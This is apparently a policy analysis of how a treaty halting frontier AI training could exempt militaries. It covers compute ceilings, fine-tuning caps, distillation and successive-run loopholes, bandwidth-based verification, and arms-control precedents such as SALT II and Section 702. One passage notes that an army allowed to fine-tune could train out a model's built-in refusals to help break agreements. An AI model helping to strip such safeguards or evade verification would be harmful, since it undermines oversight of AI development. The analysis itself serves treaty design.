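Classified research would largely defeat this method. To estimate the rate of progress, analysts need each model's training compute, capabilities and release date. Companies often withhold the training compute, which is a main reason current estimates are so poor. For a secret military model, analysts would have none of this information. A halt would also stop most of the civilian research from which the panel could draw its conclusions. The panel might then see almost no progress and leave the ceiling unchanged while military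 laboratories moved ahead. It would need test results from the military models themselves, provided through confidential reporting.

A delay before a treaty takes effect also loosens the ceiling. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI may advance while countries negotiate, whereas nuclear weapons developed over decades. If a ceiling took effect 18 months after negotiators agreed on it, a factor of six a year would make it about 15 times looser than they intended. They could prevent this by counting the yearly cuts from the date they set the ceiling.

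The voting rule matters as much as the rate of the yearly cut. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China are the Council's first members and each has a veto, so either could keep its military ceiling high by refusing to agree to a cut. The parties could avoid this by writing the yearly cut into the exemption, so that it takes effect unless both governments agree to suspend it.

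## Exempting only deployment and fine-tuning

The parties could also exempt only what armed forces do after pre-training. An army could then run any model that existed when the halt began and adapt it to its own work, but it could not train a new large model from scratch.

Exempting only deployment and fine-tuning is close to how the US military already works, so a defence ministry might accept this exemption more readily than a low compute ceiling.

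### What an army would keep

An intelligence service could keep using its existing models to translate intercepts, search satellite images and write software. Their general knowledge would slowly go out of date, because it ends where their pre-training data end. Software can make up for much of this by finding recent documents and adding them to the prompt, which counts as deployment because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning would cover what documents can't easily supply, such as skill in a rare dialect or in reading the output of a classified sensor. Small new models, such as those for sorting radar signals, would stay legal under the halt's ordinary limits.

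Armies would lose the next generation of large models, and some would lose more than others. The United States and China have strong models of their own to adapt, but a country without a large AI developer would have to build on foreign models indefinitely, with whatever weaknesses those models have in its language.

The reference halt already lets everyone run existing models and fine-tune them up to 10^23 FLOP, so a military exemption has to allow something more. It could let armed forces fine-tune beyond that limit, or let them keep their deployment and fine-tuning secret.

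Secrecy may matter more. Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP must first report all the training code and data. The example state's 20,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^22 FLOP in about eight and a half minutes, so most serious fine-tuning would need a report. The coalition's technical body could refuse a run if its staff did not get enough access to the data, and could ask for copies of the model during and after training. Inspectors could not take data away, and the site would log what they looked at, but a service that fine-tunes on intercepted Chinese messages would still show a Chinese inspector which messages it can read.

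A drafter could meet that objection by keeping the size limits and lifting only the duty to show the data, but inspectors would then lose one of their ways of telling an adapted model from a new one.

### Where adapting ends and developing begins

Scher and colleagues count any training run after the first, general one as post-training. This line between pre-training and post-training is vague, but it does little harm in their draft. The post-training limit is a tenth of the pre-training limit, so a developer gains nothing by calling a new model an adaptation of an old one.

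An exemption for fine-tuning reverses that incentive. Suppose a military laboratory takes a small model from 2023, trains it on trillions of words of general text and calls the result an update. This is post-training in the sense that it happens after the original training, but it produces what is effectively a new model that has inherited little from the old one. Any version of the exemption that defines fine-tuning only in words, without a limit on FLOP, would permit it.

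European regulators have faced a similar problem. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain who must comply with the AI Act's rules for such models, acknowledge that some common techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The examples given are distillation, merging the parameters of several models, and quantisation, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits. The Commission therefore treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, and counts everything the same developer does afterwards as work on the same model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), such later work never creates a new model, however much compute it uses, and only an outsider who modifies the model can create one.

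That rule makes sense for paperwork, since the developer has to document the model throughout its life anyway. It would be a bad rule for a halt, because the company that built a model could go on training it for years under a defence contract and the result would always count as the old model.

#### How much of a model now comes from post-training

Post-training has become a large part of how developers build capable models, mostly through reinforcement learning. A loose rule therefore matters more than it would if post-training only refined a finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a version of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training adjusts the parameters to favor the attempts that worked.

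DeepSeek gave the clearest public example in January 2025, when it used mainly reinforcement learning to turn DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, into DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek reported that V3 solved about 39% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition and R1 about 80%. It later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, or roughly 147,000 chip-hours. At the efficiency assumed for the example state, that is at most about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of what V3 took, and the state could do the same work in an afternoon. The true figure is probably lower, because reinforcement learning seldom keeps chips so busy.

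Two papers from 2026 measure the share of compute more carefully. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the compute for one full set of language models, from pre-training to the finished reasoning versions. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the total, excluding the compute for data that models generated beforehand. The paper predicts this share will grow as models write longer chains of reasoning and learn to use tools.

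*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to runs with small models to estimate the best share of a fixed budget to devote to reinforcement learning. That share rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for models with 680 million. The exact share made little difference near the optimum, but the upward trend was robust. Frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so extending the trend to them is a guess.

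Frontier laboratories rarely publish how they split compute between pretraining and post-training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described its reinforcement learning as "at pretraining scale", which would mean roughly half the total, but it gave no compute figure. A drafter can reasonably assume that post-training takes between a sixth and a half of the compute behind a leading model. For a model of Grok 4's estimated size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is between about 8 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

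#### Compute that might escape the count

In the models that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* describes, most of the chip-hours for reinforcement learning with checkable answers went to the generator, which runs inference to write the attempts. The draft lists reinforcement learning as a kind of training run, so the natural reading is that it counts the generator's FLOP too. An army could avoid this by running a model for a month, saving the successful attempts, and training on them later, reporting only the last step as training.

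Distillation exploits the same gap. A developer gives many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's answers or to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word. Training the student takes less compute because it learns from worked answers and does not have to discover the methods itself. Since the draft does not count the compute the teacher uses to produce those answers, the army could use nearly all its chips to run the teacher and very few to train the student.

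As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A student with 100 billion parameters could therefore train on about 170 billion tokens within 10^23 FLOP, as much text as a million long books. That is ample for teaching a model the style of intelligence reports, and probably enough to pass on a good deal of a stronger model's skill.

Under this exemption, the best teacher model would date from before the halt, so distillation would mainly spread existing capability into smaller, cheaper models. The risk grows if the teacher is improving through reinforcement learning, because each round then produces better training data for the next.

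### Two ways to cap fine-tuning

MIRI's draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP per run. Scher and colleagues give no derivation for the number and describe all their thresholds as best guesses.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the modifier then has to document only the changes, and that the guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission deliberately set the threshold high enough that most people who fine-tune models would never reach it, so a halt that used it as a cap would constrain few of them.

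| Original model | Training compute, FLOP | One third of it | Compared with MIRI's 10^23 | Time on the example state's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | the same | 84 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 10 times | 14 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 500 times | 29 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | about 1,700 times | 97 days |

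For the largest models, the relative cap would let an army repeat most or all of the original reinforcement learning, while the absolute cap would limit it to 0.02 per cent of the original training compute. R1 may have needed a few times MIRI's limit of 10^23, which suggests that the limit would stop the most valuable kind of post-training, but only narrowly.

A relative cap also depends on the original model's training compute, which outsiders often don't know. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* describes the Commission's fallback for a modifier who cannot find or estimate that figure. The threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models in the Act's highest risk class, and a third of 10^23 for the others. The example state would use up the larger amount in about two days. So a ministry that knew its model's original compute might prefer to reveal it if it was large and claim not to know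 it if it was small.

#### Successive runs

Either cap fails if it applies to each run separately. The example state could finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in under an hour and a half, and about 6,000 such runs in a year. If each run started where the previous one ended, the army could legally put more training into one model in that year than Grok 4 received. Inspectors could not treat repeated runs as suspicious in themselves, since developers normally alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with a model.

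A relative cap would compound if every finished modification counted as the new original, because the permitted amount would grow by a third each time. Starting from a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the example state could complete two rounds and most of a third round in a year. After the second round, it would have a model trained with a total of almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

As with a compute ceiling, the parties would therefore have to count a model's successive versions together. Here they could start the count when the halt began and cap the total. This would be strict, because the allowance would never renew. An army that used it up on its best model in the first month could not adapt that model again, and its ministry would ask for a fresh allowance every year. Granting one each year would allow ten times as much training over ten years.

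The rule also needs a yearly limit on total compute across all models. If the army had access to 100 large models, an allowance of 10^23 FLOP for each would add up to 10^25 FLOP, and engineers could combine the gains afterwards by distillation or merging. A yearly limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow ten full-sized fine-tuning runs. Failed experiments would have to count towards the limit, though ministries would dislike this, because an uncounted experiment could turn out to have worked.

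| Version of the exemption | Most training the example state could lawfully do in a year |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without a limit | 6 × 10^26 FLOP, on one model if it liked |
| 10^23 FLOP per run, successive runs allowed | the same |
| One third of the original, successive rounds allowed | the same, starting from a model the size of Grok 4 |
| 10^23 FLOP per model since the halt began, for 100 models | 10^25 FLOP in all |
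| The same, with a yearly total of 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |

### One new missile each: SALT II

The closest precedent for separating fine-tuning from training new models is the SALT II treaty, whose negotiators had to separate modernising missiles from developing new ones. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It capped American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers and tried to slow the development of new ones. Both sides wanted to keep their existing missiles in working order, so Article X allowed modernisation and replacement. Article IV banned new types of land-based intercontinental missile, except for one new light type for each country.

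The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, defines a new type of missile by measurement. A missile was new if it differed from every missile tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or in whether any stage used liquid or solid fuel. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, their release mechanism and any decoys.

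The negotiators foresaw several ways around this. They measured every change against missiles that existed on a fixed date, so a state could not move from an old missile to a new one through a series of 4% steps. The dimensions of the one permitted new type could not change by more than 5% after its 25th test launch, or after its last launch before deployment if that came sooner. On older missile types with a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that nobody could test a missile with one light warhead and room for several more.

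SALT II never entered into force. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty on 3 January 1980, a few days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would respect its terms.

#### The SS-25

The Soviet Union named the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, as its one new type. In early 1983 it began testing a second missile, the SS-25. Moscow said this was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. Both had three stages, solid fuel and one warhead, and the Soviet names, RS-12 for the SS-13 and RS-12M for the SS-25, presented the newer missile as a version of the older one.

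The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that the SS-25 was probably a prohibited second new type, mainly because it estimated the missile's throw-weight at more than 5% above that of the SS-13. Soviet officials answered that the Americans had underestimated the older missile. The administration also argued that if the SS-25 was an old type, it broke the rule that an old type's single warhead must weigh at least half of the throw-weight. In the one test for which the Americans had data, the warhead weighed less than that.

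Neither side could prove its case to the other. The Americans had to estimate missile weights, partly from telemetry, the flight data a missile transmits by radio. Soviet engineers encrypted much of the telemetry from the SS-25 tests, and Washington called that a further violation, since the treaty forbade deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Estimates for the SS-13, the baseline for comparison, were even weaker because it had flown most of its tests before American monitoring was good. SALT II came with an agreed count of each side's weapons but no agreed weights for each missile.

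By the end of 1985, with the missile in service, the administration had dropped the word "probable". In May 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations, including the SS-25, when he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits. That November the US Air Force exceeded one of those limits by equipping another B-52 with cruise missiles. Reagan's government also had its own reasons to want to be free of the treaty, since the United States had already used its one permitted new type on the MX missile and was planning a second, the small Midgetman.

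#### What the dispute implies for a limit on fine-tuning

A relative cap, such as the Commission's one-third rule, is only as reliable as its baseline. The baseline here is the original model's training compute, which plays the same role as the SS-13's throw-weight, and companies often keep it secret. If the parties want a relative cap, they should collect the training compute figures for every exempt model before they sign. An absolute cap like MIRI's needs no baseline, which is a good reason to prefer it whatever number the parties choose.

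The fixed reference date is worth copying. A limit on fine-tuning could count all training since the halt began, just as SALT II measured changes to missiles against the types flight-tested as of 1 May 1979.

The missile case also shows that a rule based on measurable features can miss what makes a new weapon valuable. The SS-25 travelled on a heavy truck, which made it harder to find and destroy than the silo-based SS-13, but the treaty's 5% rule did not cover mobility. A separate protocol had banned mobile launchers, but only until the end of 1981. FLOP counts have the same weakness, because an army with good training data could give a model an important new skill, such as breaking into computer networks without help, using far less than 10^23 FLOP.

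### What deployed models could do for AI research

Exempting deployment is safe only if running models does not itself advance frontier AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of the time would not obviously do so, but the AI companies' reports from 2026 make that judgement look outdated.

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

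There are good reasons to discount these figures. Both companies measured themselves, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and both companies gain commercially from appearing to be ahead. Much of a laboratory's code is routine, so writing a large share of it does not mean making a large share of the discoveries. Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' results.

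The evidence so far suggests that deployed models considerably speed up the engineering side of AI research, but it has not shown that they can replace the judgement of good researchers. That speedup may already be enough to weaken a halt. Suppose the example state's chips could run 20,000 copies of a capable model at once, one copy per chip on average. The state's researchers could have each copy look for ways to train better models with less compute, and every success would make the limits on training less restrictive.

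Those copies would still need training compute to test their ideas. A yearly limit that counted failed experiments would slow the work, though many small tests would still fit within it.

The parties could also exempt armed forces from the limits on fine-tuning but hold them to the halt's ban on research into better training methods. The ban would be hard to check because inference is harder to monitor than training. Companies already scan what people ask their models, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons, but a military would not let a foreign body scan its analysts' questions.

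In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest designing models that refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work. An exemption for fine-tuning would weaken this safeguard, because an army allowed to retrain its models could train the refusals out.

### Telling training from deployment

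This design depends on knowing whether a chip is running a model or training one. The most promising test that keeps the army's code and data private uses the connections between chips.

When many chips train one model together, each group of chips works on part of the data and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then have to combine their results before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, each group's results take up 200 gigabytes. Running the model produces only text, at a few bytes per token, so a group of chips that wrote 100,000 tokens a second would send out less than half a megabyte each second.

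Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. At 10 megabits a second, text would pass easily through the outside connection, but one uncompressed set of changes to the model would take nearly two days to send. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not need to see any code. The method needs only minor changes to existing equipment.

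The method suits text, but armies also want models to examine satellite images and drone video, which need much faster connections. Engineers are also learning to train with less communication by letting each group work alone for longer and compressing what the groups exchange. If they compressed the 200 gigabytes a hundredfold, sending it would take less than half an hour. Scher and Thiergart count progress in such distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. Reinforcement learning is a further problem, because the groups that write attempts at a task send out only text, just as they would when answering analysts' questions.

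The size of each group matters even more for a fine-tuning limit. A group of 128 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in nine days with no outside connection. In a year it could reach 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's training took. Slow cables would stop the example state from combining all its chips on one enormous model, but not from breaking a limit of 10^23 FLOP in any of its 156 groups. Groups of 16 chips would need 73 days for the same run, but they would have barely enough memory to run the largest models, so a ministry would probably resist groups that small.

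Inspectors would have to rely on other measurements. Power meters might show a difference between the two kinds of work, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work from such outside signs if a state was trying to deceive inspectors. They consider it more feasible if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what each workload looks like. Inspectors could also check the army's declarations of how it used its chips.

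Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of verification more broadly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six separate ways to check what chips are doing. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between them, and sensors for things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade all three until there has been substantial research. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. These are available now, but they depend on someone being willing to talk or unable to lie well, and the staff of a military data centre have security clearances and strong reasons for loyalty.

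Baker and colleagues also limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A single fine-tuning run is far smaller. For example, a run of 10^23 FLOP takes 28 hours on 1,000 chips. Even if all six methods worked as hoped, they might catch an army that was pre-training a frontier model but miss one that was fine-tuning ten times as much as it had declared.

The parties could reduce the problem by physically separating training from running models. They could allow training only in one small room at each listed site, with a counted number of chips and fast connections, and keep all other chips in groups with slow connections for running models. Chips that can only run models would also help, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the technologies that need an early start. Until such chips exist, one group of 128 chips training in secret for three months would double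 a yearly total of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would need instruments on every group as well as in the training room.

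## Putting a time limit on the exemption

A compute ceiling or a fine-tuning rule limits how much an army may train, and the parties can add a time limit to either one to restrict how long the training may continue.

Negotiators who agree on "a five-year limit" need to say what ends after five years. If only the exemption ends, armed forces come under the same 10^24 FLOP ban as everyone else, and the halt becomes stricter. If the halt itself ends, everybody can train models of any size.

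The best-known expiry dates in arms control apply to whole agreements. Since New START expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited American or Russian strategic warheads. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a series of expiry dates. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, and for fifteen years to enrich no further than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Each expiry would have left Iran freer than before, and American opponents of the deal argued that Iran only had to wait. The deal broke down before these limits expired. The United States left in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions in September 2025.

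### Finke's plan for ending a halt

In a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Finke considers how a limit on training compute should end. The paper covers the halt as a whole, not military exemptions, but its criteria are useful for both.

Finke judges seven possible triggers for raising the limit by four criteria, listed here from most to least weight. Accuracy means that the trigger reflects how far the risks from AI have fallen, even if companies with money at stake try to satisfy it artificially. Preservation of sovereignty means that a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. Verifiability means that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the trigger has happened. Precedent means that similar clauses have worked in earlier treaties.

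| Trigger for relaxing the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | medium | high | low | medium |
| Fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A global AI development project exists | medium | high | low | low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
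| Conditions to be written later | not rated | not rated | high | medium |

These ratings are one author's qualitative judgements. A fixed date rates well on verifiability because anyone can check whether it has passed, and badly on accuracy because it isn't tied to the danger. Finke adds that developers who expect the halt to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand, and that interested parties would know when to lobby.

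The recommended halt would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. An extension would also need agreement, so if the parties agreed on nothing, the halt would presumably end for all of them.

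Under Finke's proposal, a state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The other parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice.

The low mark for accuracy matters less for an exemption than for a halt. Ending a halt too early could have irreversible results, whereas if an exemption ends too early, a defence ministry loses some AI training and the parties can grant it a new exemption.

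#### The date of Japan's notice

Finke cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a relative success but gets its ending wrong. Finke gives the treaty a minimum term of about 14 years, then places Japan's notice at the end of a "24-year period". Under Article XXIII, the treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936, and any power could end it then or later with two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just before the deadline for ending it on the earliest date, so the treaty ended less than 15 years after it was signed.

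The navies used the two years to prepare. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended. Japan had started designing the *Yamato* while the treaty was still in force and began building it in November 1937. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons, while the treaty's limit had been 35,000.

### Who has to act

The designs for ending an exemption differ mainly in what happens if nobody agrees on anything.

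| Design | Who has to act | If talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | the government that wants a new exemption | the exemption ends |
| Expiry unless all parties renew | the government that wants to keep it, by winning every party's consent | the exemption ends |
| Yearly application for a stated amount | the government that wants to train, every year, with reasons | no allowance for the next year |
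| Shrinking allowance | any government that wants to stop the decline | the allowance keeps falling |
| Expiry when a condition is met | whoever wants the exemption to end, by proving the condition | the exemption continues |

A fixed expiry and a renewable one differ little in law, because the parties can always amend the treaty to extend the exemption. In practice, a renewal clause puts an extension on the agenda and leads every defence ministry to expect approval.

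The strictness of the unanimous renewal requirement depends on who votes. In the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China could renew each other's exemptions. A vote that includes states with no exemption would be a better check.

With a yearly application, a government has to name an amount and defend it, and other parties can see how the request changes from year to year. A shrinking allowance needs no yearly negotiation, but somebody has to decide in advance how fast it shrinks.

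An exemption that expires only when a condition is met has the weakest default, because it continues until then. If it ends once inspectors can check a military data centre without seeing its data, for example, the ministry that holds the exemption gains from every delay in developing the inspection method. Finke sees a similar problem with a halt that ends only if no AI incidents occur, because someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an incident. The parties could instead let the exemption continue only while an independent panel certifies each year that the method does not yet exist. If the panel could not agree, the exemption would end.

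Drafters should be most wary of automatic renewal, under which the exemption continues unless the parties vote to end it. A single beneficiary with a veto in the Council could then keep the exemption in force indefinitely.

### Methyl bromide, an exemption that shrank

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers the best example of yearly applications. Farmers used methyl bromide, a gas that damages ozone, to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop making and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

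A government had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market, that no feasible alternative existed, and that it was trying to find one. It nominated a tonnage for each use, and a committee of technical experts reviewed the request. The ban applied unless the parties then approved an amount, normally for one year.

This default put pressure on the countries that wanted exemptions. When the parties failed to agree on the 2005 amounts at their November 2003 meeting, they had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March, the first in the treaty's history.

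The United States received the largest share. It had used about 25,500 tonnes in 1991, the baseline year, and by 2003 the treaty limited it to 30% of that amount. Its exemption for 2005, including gas from existing stocks, was about 9,550 tonnes, or 37% of the baseline. So in its first year the exemption allowed the United States more than it had been allowed to make or import just before the ban.

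| Year | US critical-use exemption, tonnes | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |

The 2016 exemption was the last for the United States. Over those eleven years the amount fell by an average of 29% a year.

The treaty also exempts the gas for quarantine, mainly to treat timber and farm goods before shipping, with no limit and no yearly application. That use has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide. The comparison suggests that the yearly review helped, but the two uses also differ in other ways. Many importing countries require the quarantine treatment, and strawberry growers had other chemicals to try.

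An army would have more trouble replacing large training runs than farmers had replacing methyl bromide. The same rate of decline would also be too slow for compute, because a tonne of methyl bromide does the same damage every year, while training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, an army's effective compute would more than double each year even if its allowance shrank by 29%.

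### Chemical weapons, a deadline that moved

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states with declared stockpiles ten years to destroy them, with interim targets of 1%, 20% and 45%. The deadline was 29 April 2007, and the other parties could extend it by at most five years.

The two largest holders missed both dates. By April 2012, when the longest permitted extension ran out, the United States had destroyed roughly 90% of the about 28,000 tonnes it had declared, and Russia had destroyed around 60% of its larger stockpile. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline.

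Neither government was trying to keep a usable arsenal. Destroying nerve agents safely was expensive, Russia relied partly on foreign money, and residents near the American depots in Kentucky and Colorado fought plans to burn the agents. The other states had few good options, since expelling the two countries would have ended the inspections. In December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the work continue under extra reporting and planned completion dates, without declaring a violation.

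This worked tolerably well because shells awaiting destruction add no new capability, and the stocks kept shrinking under inspection during the delay. Under a military exemption, an extension "until the site can close" would let the site keep training, so delay would add to the leakage. The parties could allow a late closure without adding to the leakage if training stopped on the original date and only the dismantling ran late.

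### Section 702, a sunset that kept moving

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each person. A special court approved the programme for up to a year at a time. Unlike a treaty, the law needed only one legislature to renew it, but it has the longest record of the security powers with end dates discussed here.

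Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an automatic repeal date. Congress set a new date in each of the next four renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). It then passed two short extensions in 2026.

| Congress acted | New expiry date |
|---|---|
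| July 2008 | end of 2012 |
| December 2012 | end of 2017 |
| January 2018 | end of 2023 |
| December 2023 | April 2024 |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 |
| 17 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 |

The programme grew throughout, from an estimated 129,080 targets in 2017 (HSToday, *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*) to 349,823 in 2025 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026, citing official figures). ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) attributes year-to-year changes to many causes, including world events and new technology. The expiry dates evidently did not prevent this growth, although the renewals did not cause all of it.

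The dates did give critics some influence. Congress has generally amended the law when reauthorising it, and in 2024 it banned one disputed kind of collection and tightened the FBI's rules for searching the data for information about Americans. The same act also widened the power by adding drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and covering more kinds of company. A renewal conference for a military exemption would give the same opportunities to those who want to narrow the exemption and those who want to widen it.

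#### The lapse of 2026

In April 2026 Republican leaders in the House failed to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the law for ten days (Michigan Public, 2026). At the end of the month the House passed a six-week extension by 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). The House had also approved a renewal until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up, and the law lapsed a week later.

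Collection continued anyway. In March, the court had approved the programme for another year, and the law's transition rules keep existing orders in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The agencies can therefore go on collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). He still wanted a quick renewal because he worried that companies might stop cooperating.

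Something similar happened in 2008, when a temporary predecessor of Section 702 expired. The surveillance court ruled that orders issued to companies before the expiry still bound them. Three other surveillance provisions lapsed in 2020, but the agencies could still use them in investigations that had begun earlier (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

Supporters also looked for ways around the lapse. Six days before it, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to identify other methods of collection and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, and an agency that relies on a power this heavily will not give it up easily. By mid-November, members of both parties were trying to restore the law before the new Congress arrived, possibly through the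 annual defence bill, where lawmakers would not get a separate vote on it.

A military exemption could also lapse only partially. If the halt's technical body approved the example state's training a year at a time, an approval issued on the exemption's last day would permit another 10^25 FLOP, raising the total under a two-year exemption by half. The treaty should state that every approval ends on the day the exemption does.

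### Two years or five

Suppose the example state may use 10^25 FLOP for training in any twelve months. The exemption's length matters far more if this allowance stays fixed than if it falls over time.

| | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Total with a fixed allowance | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The same total, converted to first-year methods | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
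| Total if the allowance falls by two-thirds a year | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The middle row assumes that training methods keep improving threefold a year, though a halt on research would probably slow this. On that assumption, a five-year exemption allows only 2.5 times as much arithmetic as a two-year one, but 30 times as much after adjusting for better methods. A single run of 10^25 FLOP in the fifth year would be equivalent to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP with first-year methods, more than Grok 4's estimated training compute.

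If the allowance falls at the same rate as methods improve, the fourth and fifth years of the exemption add almost nothing. A drafter who has won a steep yearly cut could therefore concede a longer term with little loss, but one who has to accept a fixed allowance should insist on a short term.

A yearly total also removes most of the incentive to rush before the expiry date, because the example state could not do two years' training in the last month. If the parties granted one budget of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole five years, the state could use it all in the first 29 days and spend the rest of the term improving its next request. If they capped only individual runs, the state could still rush in the final year.

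### What remains afterwards

After the exemption expires, an army would still have the models it had already trained. Nobody can prove that an army has deleted every copy of a model, so a rule requiring exempt models to be deleted on the expiry date would mainly bind honest governments. A more useful rule would bar further training of those models but let the army keep running them. Even then, a model trained in the month before expiry could stay in service for years, and the army could use it to generate training data for smaller models.

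Know-how would also remain after the exemption ended. After five years, the state's engineers would know which methods worked at 10^25 FLOP and, almost as usefully, which failed. They could take that knowledge to a company as soon as they left government.

The chips also stay where they are, because the army needs them to run finished models. Permitted training would use so little of the example state's computing capacity that losing the exemption would hardly change its data centres. The state could repeat a year's permitted training within a week whenever the rules allowed it or it decided to break them.

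#### Preparing for renewal, or for the end of the halt

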